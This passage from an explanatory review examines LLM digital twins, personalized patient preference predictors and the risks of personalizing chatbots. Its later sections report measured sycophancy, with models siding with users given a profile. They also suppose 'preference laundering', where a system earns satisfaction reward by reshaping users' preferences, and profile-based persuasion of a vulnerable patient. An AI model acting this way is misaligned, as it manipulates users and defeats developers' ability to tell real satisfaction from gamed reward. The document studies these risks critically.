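| **Correlation with the model's answers** | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.64 | |

The correlations for each person are high because all three care more about accuracy than about emoji. But for each statement, the model gives the same answer for all three people, so its answers can't show who agrees more strongly. Peng and colleagues count the correlation across people as zero in such cases. Only a correlation across people tests whether the model's answers reflect differences between them, such as Ruth wanting bad news first when Leila doesn't.

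Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation using the Twin-2K-500 data and six models. The correlations across questions for one person were medium to large. The correlations across people for one question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study's high correlations were calculated across questions for each person. Such correlations can make twins look much more accurate than they are. In the study's personality results, twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five traits, but their average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale was no better than giving everyone the sample average. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the correlation to 0.86 and cut the error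 to 0.47.

Twins can also reproduce a psychological effect without predicting how individuals differ in their responses. People are more willing to gamble when a choice describes losses than when it describes the same outcomes as gains. In the Twin-2K-500 data, this framing effect was 0.76 standard deviations for the people and 0.94 for their twins. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, subtracted the average answer to each version of the question and correlated the remaining differences among people with those among their twins. The correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave essentially no information about which people were more willing to gamble than others who saw the same version. The median correlation across 12 such experiments was 0.028.

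### Why twins are too much alike

Peng and colleagues call one of the main faults "insufficient individuation", meaning that the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. The twins' answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with the full record differed from those of the people they simulated by an average of 0.252. They differed by only 0.175 from the answers of a model with no personal data, and by 0.132 from those of twins based on demographics.

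These distances exaggerate the problem somewhat. People don't repeat their own answers exactly, so even a perfect twin would be some distance from the person, while responses to two prompts from the same model share that model's tendencies. A smaller spread can also be appropriate, just as partial pooling pulls uncertain estimates together. If a source of information correlates with people's answers at 0.2, the predictions with the lowest squared error should have a fifth of the answers' standard deviation.

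Partial pooling, however, pulls estimates toward the population average, while the twins stay close to the model's defaults. For a typical outcome, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Ruth's twin could therefore move toward an answer that isn't typical of other people either.

Park and colleagues made a similar comparison for 200 of their participants. Twins based on demographics matched the model's generic answers 75 percent of the time and the person's answers 61 percent of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64 percent of the time and the person's 73 percent. A twin can therefore be closer to its person than to the model's defaults, at least on these questions.

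People with unusual answers are still the hardest to simulate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models use people's Facebook posts to fill in a personality questionnaire on their behalf. The models did better for people who scored near the middle of each trait's scale. For people at the extremes, they often gave moderate scores or did well at only one end of the scale. Peng and colleagues also found that digital twins tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views.

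### Stronger models and better evidence

The interview twins seem to capture much more about individuals than the twins in the 19 studies. A stronger model explains only part of this. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarizes a version of the interview study from before it moved to Claude Opus 5.5. In that version, twins with interviews and survey answers reached 86 percent of people's own consistency, compared with 74 percent for demographics alone. With Opus 5.5, the figures are about 92 and 76 percent, so most of the advantage over demographics was there before the change. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation from any setup was 0.23, with GPT-4.1.

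The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social attitudes from a person's life story and other social attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about new and often unrelated topics. When Park and colleagues tested their twins on economic games, which are less like the interview, the richer data didn't help even with Opus 5.5.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results fit this explanation. They built twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey panel, using up to 766 answers per person, and tested them on other questions drawn at random from the same survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, enough to rank two people correctly about 70 percent of the time. But only about 4 percent of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. More than half concerned migration, housing or work, where one fact about a person often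 implies another.

The 500 answers in the Twin-2K-500 record may contain little information about unrelated topics. Peng and colleagues checked this by training separate conventional statistical models for each outcome, using other people's answers to the same question. Even with training data from 650 people, the models' average correlation stayed below 0.29. Inconsistent answers alone are unlikely to explain such a low figure, because if people's first and second answers to a question correlated at 0.5, a perfect model of their lasting views would still reach √0.5, or about 0.71. The result is easier to understand given Ahn and colleagues' finding that most lasting differences between people are specific to particular questions.

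If so, a few relevant answers might be more useful than the whole record. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tested this on decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Their system used 20 people's choices to identify which earlier answers mattered. It selected seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote rules for when each set applied.

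A further test of the system used 30 new people and 20 new products. A small version of GPT-5.4 predicted 57.3 percent of choices exactly when given the full survey record, and 62.3 percent when given only the seven answers and the rules. When the same people made the choices again in a later session, the figures were 55.8 and 62.6 percent. Larger models with the full record, including the standard GPT-5.4, did not significantly outperform the small model with the seven answers.

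The people made the same choice both times in 85 percent of cases, so the twins were still far from reproducing them. The test also covered only one task and 30 people. Some of the gain may have come from the rules rather than the seven answers, because the system learned the rules from what other people said they would buy. For example, if the model had predicted too many purchases, the rules could have corrected that for everyone. Giving the model the same rules with another person's seven answers would show how much of the gain depended on the individual.

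Relevant past answers helped less in a broader test. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. With no personal data, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers. Background facts such as age and income raised this to 50.7 percent, and a summary of the person's past answers raised it to 52.1 percent. Adding the past answers most related to each set of questions raised it to 53.1 percent. The best of the three models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6 percent. The simulations did worst on questions where people's answers varied widely and for people with rare patterns of answers.

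### What survey answers can show about values

Even a twin that predicted every survey answer might not capture what a person values. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behavior when something is at stake. In their economic games, participants decided how much real money to share or keep. Twins given interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed by only 0.21, so they were more predictable than the twins made them seem. Park and colleagues attribute the twins' errors to their tendency to choose whatever would earn the most money.

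Choices with real stakes aren't a perfect guide to values either. Someone who keeps the money may wish the next day that she had shared it. Her survey answer might be closer to what she cares about on reflection, or it might only be what she thinks she ought to say. Digital twins also seem biased toward socially approved answers. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on questions where people might want to make a good impression.

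Such a bias can be large in medical choices. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death to prevent a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it. About 45 percent of people refused, but only 4 percent of their twins did. The researchers suggest that the twins' answers may reflect more trust in the medical profession than people have. Ruth has never forgiven her father's doctors, so her twin might accept a treatment that she would refuse.

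Survey questions also separate values that people have to weigh against each other in real life. Ruth might give honesty 7 out of 7 and kindness 7 out of 7. A digital twin could predict both ratings correctly and still fail to predict how she would tell her grandson about her illness.

A twin can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as by basing Ruth's answer on her nursing career when her real reason is what happened to her father. Some of the interview twins' correct answers came from inferences about people's circumstances. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work without any information about the student's values.

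Researchers could test more directly whether a twin captures a person's reasons by having it explain its answers. They could choose questions on which Ruth's twin gave her answer rather than the model's generic one, then show her its explanation beside one from another person's twin that gave the same answer. If she couldn't tell which explanation was meant to be hers, her twin would have predicted her answers without capturing her reasons for them.

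## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

An unconscious patient can't correct a wrong guess about her wishes, as Ruth can when a chatbot misjudges how she wants to hear bad news. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her doctors ask her family whether to continue it or let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

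In many countries, the guiding principle in such cases is substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a question about the patient (what would she decide now, if she could?) and an ethical claim (others should decide the same way). A predictor can help only with the question about the patient. Advance directives, in which people record their treatment wishes beforehand, could answer it directly. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation that arises, so doctors usually ask relatives.

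### How often relatives are right

Researchers test relatives by describing a medical scenario to someone who can still decide, then asking a relative to predict that person's answer. The usual source on relatives' accuracy is a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites it for the claim that even close relatives are rarely right more than 68 percent of the time. Earp and colleagues cite the same review, among others, for the claim that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. For a yes-or-no question, 68 percent is well above chance, so both claims can hold only if relatives do much worse when the best treatment is unclear than when it is clear.

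Predicting better than chance is also a weak test. Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that the most common choice among elderly patients predicted individual patients' wishes about life support as accurately as the decision-makers those patients had chosen. Knowing the patient personally therefore gave no advantage in overall accuracy, although the decision-makers and the most common choice may have been right about different patients.

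*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) compares statistical models with people's partners, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Three models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's partner, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time. This fits the long record of statistical rules matching or beating human judgment. The models were also trained on other people's answers to the same question, so they had information about how common each answer was, which a partner would not normally know.

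Changes in patients' wishes limit how accurate any prediction can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients unpredictably changed their wishes about end-of-life care. If 30 percent of patients changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, a perfect record of everyone's earlier answers would match only 70 percent of the later ones.

### From similar patients to the patient's own words

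Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would ask a large sample of people what they would want in various medical situations, and record traits such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar traits would want. For S, it might estimate that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, accept that such a prediction will not work for a patient whose preferences are too idiosyncratic.

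Their alternative is a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. People could add questionnaire answers or choices between hypothetical treatments while they were still well. The model would predict which treatment S would want, how much say she would want her family to have, and how certain she would be. It might predict that S, unlike most women similar to her, would want the feeding to continue.

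Earp and colleagues argue that, with enough personal data, a prediction can be valid even if the patient is nothing like other people. That would require a great deal of relevant data, because the model first learns patterns from other people's writing and will rely on them wherever the patient's own records lack the relevant information. One version of the proposal starts from a model trained on population surveys, which makes the similarity to partial pooling clear.

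### Is the right answer enough?

Critics of the original predictor object that relying on it could get S the treatment she would have chosen and still fail to respect her autonomy. She might refuse tube feeding because she dreads dependence, or accept it because of her faith. If she refused, it would not be because most women her age do. On the strongest version of this view, people deciding for S should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have used.

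The philosopher N. P. Sharadin connects the objection to "naked statistical evidence", which shows only how common something is in a group. Few people would convict a spectator at Roth and Tolbert's rodeo of sneaking in just because 99 percent of the crowd did.

Earp and colleagues reply that one way to respect a patient's autonomy is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Suppose S's husband remembers her saying that she would want to be fed, but doesn't know why. Few people would object if he told her doctors. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a grandfather who wants a certain treatment decision if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery. His family can respect that wish even if they don't understand it.

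These examples show that other people don't have to understand a patient's reasons. They give less support to predictions from demographics, because the husband is passing on something S decided. Her reasons shaped what she told him, but they didn't affect the facts a demographic prediction relies on, such as her age.

Patients may also care more about the result than about how others reach it. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that relatives often don't know what patients want. This is some evidence that patients care more about the result, but it doesn't show that the other patients would accept a prediction made from their religion or their old social media posts. If a patient strongly objected to such a method, using it would override one of her wishes even if it correctly predicted the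 treatment she would want.

It is also unclear what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a patient needs an intravenous drug but would have refused it out of a fear of needles. The critic Schwan asks whether a predictor should aim at the choice she would have made or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose her values, and would give her the drug despite her phobia. But researchers test predictors against the choices people make in hypothetical scenarios, so a model that correctly predicted her refusal would score well and still recommend the wrong treatment by Earp and colleagues' standard.

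### Treating the patient as an individual

The autonomy objection resembles the broader philosophical claim that people have a right to be treated as individuals and not just as members of groups. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that even training on a patient's own data may not satisfy this claim, because information about a patient is different from the patient's own beliefs and commitments. For example, a model might learn that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. If it applies this pattern to a patient with the same habits, it uses her personal data only to place her in a narrower group.

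The right to be treated as an individual can't require evidence that we can interpret without relying on facts about other people. If a patient, S, once wrote to a friend that she would hate to be kept alive by a tube, reading this as a refusal of tube feeding relies on what people usually mean by such words. A more workable test is whether the evidence would probably have been different if S had wanted something else. If she had wanted to be kept alive whatever her condition, she probably wouldn't have written that message, but she would have been the same age and might well have ordered the same food. By this test, a personalized predictor treats S as an individual only when its prediction depends on evidence like the message.

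Marchegiani thinks the predictor is unnecessary in those cases, because her family could read the message themselves. Without such evidence, the model would still give an answer, and nobody could tell from the answer that it came from general patterns. Repeating the question may not expose the problem. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 language models ten times each. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases. When 25 physicians considered the same cases, neither option won more than 70 percent support in 24 of the 50, and the models' recommendations varied no more on cases that divided the physicians. These models were giving advice rather than predicting a patient's wishes, but a family could easily mistake similar consistency in a predictor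 for knowledge of the patient.

As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. But many remarks that are weak evidence individually might together support a prediction, and a language model might combine them better than a tired family could. Marchegiani accepts that the model's accuracy without direct evidence is an open question.

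The search tool relies on generalizations about groups too. Marchegiani's sample output includes an email in which the patient calls her faith a big part of who she is, and presents it as evidence that she might want treatment to continue. The email is evidence of that only if she shares a view common among religious people. The tool's advantage is that her family can see the email and reject the inference.

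### Distorted and outdated records

A patient's own words can still mislead. In another of Marchegiani's examples, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and her messages and posts often repeat this view. She has recently told a close friend that she has doubts, but she hides them from her family because she fears their judgment. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Giving recent messages more weight might not help, because she still tells her family the old view. The search tool would show both the old view and her doubts, but it would leave the decision to the relatives she was hiding those doubts from.

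Several critics object to using social media as a source because people post flattering versions of themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that people may also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care with a doctor, for example by playing up religious or family values. That is a fair point, but people in that discussion are at least answering questions about their care, whereas a model has to infer their wishes from posts about other things.

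Unlike a chatbot user, S also can't open her profile and delete a mistake, so a predictor must be corrected before the patient loses the ability to decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make such decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios. Nine of them revised at least one of their stated preferences. After the fourth scenario, one lowered two ratings, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". A questionnaire completed once would have kept the original ratings.

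The agent also influenced the people training it. They agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time, but one of the researchers warned in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that they may just have been going along with it. In about 12 percent of cases, the agent opposed a person's first choice and the person then accepted its reasoning. If the 86.7 percent includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about 75 percent of the time. The agent may have helped some of these people discover what they really thought and talked others out of it.

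### Tests of language models

There is still little evidence on whether language models can predict real patients' treatment wishes. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients whose answers came from data on real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* reports that models such as GPT-4 were about 70 percent accurate in earlier work, but they were predicting average choices from data in which patients had similar preferences. That work doesn't show whether a model can predict the choices of a patient who differs from the rest.

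A test on a related moral question suggests that how a system uses personal data matters. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but this made them little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 percent of the time when people had to pick one of the patients, so the decisions contained useful information about the individual that prompting failed to extract. These decisions were about strangers, however, and people may reason differently about their own care.

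Earp and colleagues hope that a model built from a long interview about medical values could reach about 85 percent accuracy, far above most relatives. The figure comes from an early version of Park and colleagues' interview study, which measured accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Later twins based on interviews alone matched only about 69 percent of people's actual answers to a general social survey. The 85 percent is therefore not comparable with the 68 percent for relatives. Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype when they published in April 2026.

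### Equal accuracy on different grounds

Even if a personalized predictor were no more accurate than a demographic one, the two could be wrong about different people. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 30 would accept it. Predicting refusal for everyone would be right for 70 patients and wrong for all 30 in the minority. A predictor that uses each patient's own statements might be right about 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30. It is also right about 70 patients in total, but a patient in the minority now has a 70 percent chance of getting the treatment she would have chosen, rather than no chance. However, 21 patients in the majority would now get the wrong treatment.

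The grounds for a prediction can matter even when two predictors give the same answer. Suppose Ruth is unconscious with pneumonia, and both predict that she would refuse a ventilator. One relies on survey answers from people of her age with her cancer. The other relies on a message in which she wrote that she wanted no machines once she had no chance of talking to her grandson again. Then her doctors report that a few days on the ventilator would probably let her wake up and speak. Her age and diagnosis haven't changed, so the first predictor can help only if its survey happened to cover this situation. Her message is now a reason to accept the ventilator, because she would probably be able to talk to her grandson again.

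## Risks of personalization and who sets its limits

Personalization can harm people even when the system's guesses about them are right. A chatbot with an accurate profile of a user could tell them only what they want to hear, or reveal their illness in an email it drafts to someone else. Supporters of personalized alignment accept these risks but argue that training on pooled preferences also does serious harm.

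### The case for individual alignment

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that pooled training is already a kind of personalization, because it fits the model to the workers who supply the judgments. Five contractors produced half of one early dataset, and about 20 workers produced 80 percent of another. Developers now use larger datasets and AI judges, but the resulting models still reflect particular tastes. If no standard is neutral, there is a good case for fitting the system to the person who uses it.

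Gârbacea adds that people can be in the minority on several matters at once. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of five unrelated questions of style, and the system always follows the majority preference. It then suits only about 8 percent of users on all five (0.6⁵).

The simplest objection to changing pooled models is that many people seem satisfied with them. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never had a personalized model to compare. Participants in the *PRISM-X* experiment did have one, and training for the individual scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 above pooled training. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, but that benchmark is built from people's own reviews, emails and articles, so it tests how well a model reproduces someone's writing rather than whether that person prefers its replies.

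Gârbacea has a stronger answer to the objection that personalization costs too much, since one graphics processor can run a shared model with thousands of small user-specific additions. Others object that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that tastes in style are fairly stable, while wishes that depend on urgency or mood require more sophisticated models. But such models would need more data from each person, and even simple ones have so far improved little with real users' data.

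### Who loses when a system adapts

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority preferences get better replies and everyone else does as well as before. This would be true if the system could identify the minority without mistakes.

Suppose 30 of 100 users want blunt news, and the system correctly identifies 60 percent of them but wrongly picks out 10 percent of the other 70. Eighteen people gain and seven lose. If the system is set to require stronger evidence, it might identify only 20 percent of the minority and misjudge 1 percent of the majority, so that six people gain and, on average, fewer than one loses. Both versions help more people than they harm, but the stricter version reduces harm at the expense of helping fewer people. An off switch would let users who noticed a mistake return to the standard reply.

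Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that minority communities could bear most of the burden of giving feedback, because the default behavior fits them worst. A cautious system also stays close to the average when it has little data about a new user, so Ruth would get the least personalized help in her first conversations, which might be the ones about her scan.

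### Flattery, narrowed answers and irrelevant facts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured three side effects in 13 models using 3,000 test cases. They compared replies written with no personal information, with memories of past conversations, with a profile, and with both. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotions and preferences. The table gives averages across the models, on a scale where 100 is best:

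| Measure | No personal information | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal facts | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting flattery | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile lowered all three scores more than the memories did.

The first measure used questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Scores with a profile differed widely between models, with GPT-5.4-mini at 97.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 26.5. The near-perfect starting score is automatic, because a model with no personal information has nothing irrelevant to mention. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 4.3 percent, which is a more telling result.

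Okite and colleagues found a possible reason for such errors. When a question needs several steps of reasoning, a preference for short answers can lead the model to skip some. When given a preference, one small model, Mistral 7B, missed 26 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without one. Some of these misses may be due to chance, because the measure counts only questions the model got right the first time.

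For the second measure, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles. They collected the suggestions from all the replies, about 20 per request, and identified which would be useful to each user. Personalized replies left out more of the useful suggestions, and the omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. If Ruth asked how to spend the summer, she might well prefer a short list, but a chatbot given her diagnosis might leave out the long trip she would have chosen if she had seen it.

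The flattery tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using cases in which other members had judged that the poster did. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5 percent of the time without a profile, and more often with one. When another test reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8 percent of the replies reversed as well.

Such a reversal isn't always flattery. The answer should depend on Ruth's preferences if she asks which of two holidays would suit her, but not if she asks whether chemotherapy is likely to lengthen her life. The study's flattery score penalizes any drift toward the user's preferences, so it may also penalize good personalization. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be desirable. They also found that people's ratings of usefulness did not track the measured risks.

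The test cases were also deliberately difficult, using memories that were related to the question but did not help answer it. The results therefore show how models handle such memories, not whether personalization does more harm than good in everyday use. An AI judge supplied many of the scores. Six people agreed with 84 to 90 percent of its verdicts in a sample of 102, but they could see its explanations, which may have influenced them.

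The researchers also had the model consider, before replying, whether the personal information was necessary. With both a profile and memories, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant facts from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, compared with 71.3 without personal information. Its score for avoiding flattery rose from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 without personal information. A developer could therefore fairly easily stop a chatbot from mentioning Ruth's nursing career, but would find it harder to stop her profile from affecting which options it gives her or whether it agrees with her.

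### Stereotypes from thin data

When a system has little information about a user, it may fill the gaps with assumptions based on similar people or demographics. Kirk and colleagues describe an earlier system that inferred values from single remarks. It took "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence. It took a comment about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity, though the parent may only have been tired. Models make similar mistakes when they extract profiles from conversations.

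Group data can still improve predictions, as the nurses' average did for Ruth. But two people who ask the same question may get different answers because of their age or sex, and neither will notice. A sensible compromise is to use group data only where mistakes are easy to see and correct. A woman over seventy can correct a chatbot that wrongly assumes she wants larger headings, but she may never find out that it left out an aggressive treatment because it assumed she wouldn't want one.

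### Preferences that the system freezes or shapes

People can judge only the replies they see. Suppose a system concludes that Ruth likes bluntness and then gives her only blunt replies. If illness later makes her want gentler ones, her ratings will cover only blunt replies, and she may not think to ask for a change. The system could offer her a gentler reply now and then, though she would sometimes dislike it.

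Gârbacea worries that systems that satisfy people's current preferences too well could remove the friction that leads them to reconsider those preferences. Someone who always gets arguments for her existing views has little reason to revise them.

A system could also change what people want. If developers reward it for satisfying users, it can earn that reward either by meeting their preferences or by shifting those preferences toward ones that are easier to meet. Gârbacea calls the second outcome "preference laundering", because the system's own objectives come to look like the user's wishes. High satisfaction ratings wouldn't show which had happened. A developer could test for preference laundering by randomly giving some users an unpersonalized system and comparing how the two groups' preferences change over several months.

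Systems trained on pooled preferences can also shape people's opinions. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question rose by nearly 70 percent after prolonged use of language models. This suggests that a shared model can make opinions more alike, but pooled preferences may not be the cause, since developers may also instruct their models to stay neutral.

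### Manipulation and privacy

A profile that helps a chatbot explain something to Ruth could also help it persuade her. If it records her distrust of doctors, fear of being managed and love for her grandson, a company selling an unproven cancer treatment could use all three. Gârbacea replies that imposing majority norms on everyone is also a form of manipulation. This only partly answers the concern, because journalists and regulators can examine a message that everybody receives, while only Ruth sees the one written for her.

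Deleting sensitive facts from a profile doesn't remove all the privacy risk. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer health, politics or sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless. Claude doesn't store health information by default, but a stored note that Ruth wants survival figures without softening would reveal almost as much as her diagnosis.

### Other people and common standards

Some personalized replies affect people who never agreed to them, such as the grandson who receives a message that the chatbot helped Ruth write. Kirk and colleagues give a more serious example, in which someone adapts a model to produce misogynistic comments in bulk. If the system were judged only by user satisfaction, this would count as a success, because that user would be fully satisfied.

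Personalization could also reduce the information people have in common. If chatbots select facts and arguments to suit each user, citizens may find it harder to debate the same issue. Kirk and colleagues base this concern largely on experience with social media, so it remains a plausible risk rather than a measured effect of personalized chatbots.

Common standards also make a system easier to check. Gârbacea argues that safety rules can stay the same for everyone while style varies, but auditors would still have to confirm that the rules hold for every profile. In one experiment, fitting a reward model to a single simulated user lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 percent. If a safety rule fails for one profile in a thousand, an auditor who tests 100 random profiles has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. The auditor would need to test about 3,000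 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

### A fixed limit with freedom inside it

Most proposals for managing these risks are forms of bounded personalization, which sets the same outer limit for everyone and lets replies vary within it. In symbols, the system looks for the reply y that

maximizes r_u(x, y), subject to y being in A

where r_u is the user's own reward for a reply to prompt x, and A is the set of allowed replies, which is the same whoever is asking. A developer could instead subtract a penalty for harmful replies, but a strong enough preference would then outweigh the penalty. Under a fixed limit, no preference can.

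Kirk and colleagues divide the rules into three tiers. The first contains restrictions that reflect the law, such as bans on terrorist content, and the company that provides the model must enforce them. In the second, that company or an application developer adds rules that may forbid certain outputs or require them, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis. In the third, users state their own preferences. No tier can override the one above it, so a user's preferences can't remove a company's rule or a legal restriction.

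Gârbacea would let an AI system's behavior adapt to a user only where that behavior mainly affects them. This resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows interference with people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. But Gârbacea also wants factual accuracy to be the same for everyone, which the harm principle doesn't clearly support. If a patient asks for a falsely hopeful prognosis, she may be the only person harmed. A better reason for refusing is that she will make decisions based on the answer and, on reflection, probably wouldn't want to base them on false information.

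The limit is also less clear when a chatbot leaves information out. Suppose Leila, another patient, asks the chatbot never to give her survival figures. It can respect her wish without saying anything false. But if she later has to choose between an operation and comfort care, leaving the figures out could mislead her as badly as changing them. The chatbot could tell her that the figures matter for this decision and ask whether she still wants to avoid them.

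### How OpenAI draws its limit

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a new version built on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

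The levels of rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are close to Kirk and colleagues' tiers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that root-level rules, the highest kind, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can outweigh. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, leaving more of the style to users.

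The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on using memories and other context. A model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model also should not use personal information just because it is available. For example, if a user has mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. These rules address several faults that researchers have measured, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

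The Spec also covers cases where what people ask for differs from what they would want on reflection. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email. But according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. If Ruth asks for the softened reply on a bad night, the model could mention that she usually wants the facts first, but it should still give her the reply she asked for.

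Every limit on personalization overrules some users. Kirk and colleagues expect companies to set different limits, with one allowing users to align a model with far-left or far-right values and another permitting only centrist positions. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version of its document that its defaults would not work for all users. Users can change those defaults, but not the root-level rules. A user who rejects one of those rules can switch to another company, but may not find one that agrees with her.

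People also disagree about which rules are matters of style. When OpenAI retired its style guidance, it removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whichever view is right, someone had to make that decision for every user.

Gârbacea suggests making these decisions through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems set rules for citizens who disagree. This would make the limits more legitimate, but the result could again depend on the voting rule, which is the original problem of combining preferences. With bounded personalization, fewer questions need one answer for everybody. On those that remain, people in the minority are owed a better reason than being outvoted, such as the harm an exception would do to someone else.

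### Alternatives that need no model of the person

Written instructions give users some of the benefits of personalization without a hidden profile, and in the test with OpenAI's o3 model they were about as useful as an inferred persona. Users can read and change their instructions and decide what to reveal in them. But instructions don't prevent flattery, since a user can ask the chatbot to agree with her.

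A company could also let people choose among several ready-made models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to buying a suit off the rack rather than made to measure. A small selection can provide much of the benefit of personalization if people differ in only one respect. Suppose users' preferred answer lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 500 words, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the preferred length. A single model that writes 300 words has an average loss of 400²/12, or about 13,300. Four models that write 150, 250, 350 and 450 words reduce it to 100²/12, or about 830, if everyone picks the closest. That removes 94 percent of the loss without the company building a profile of anyone.

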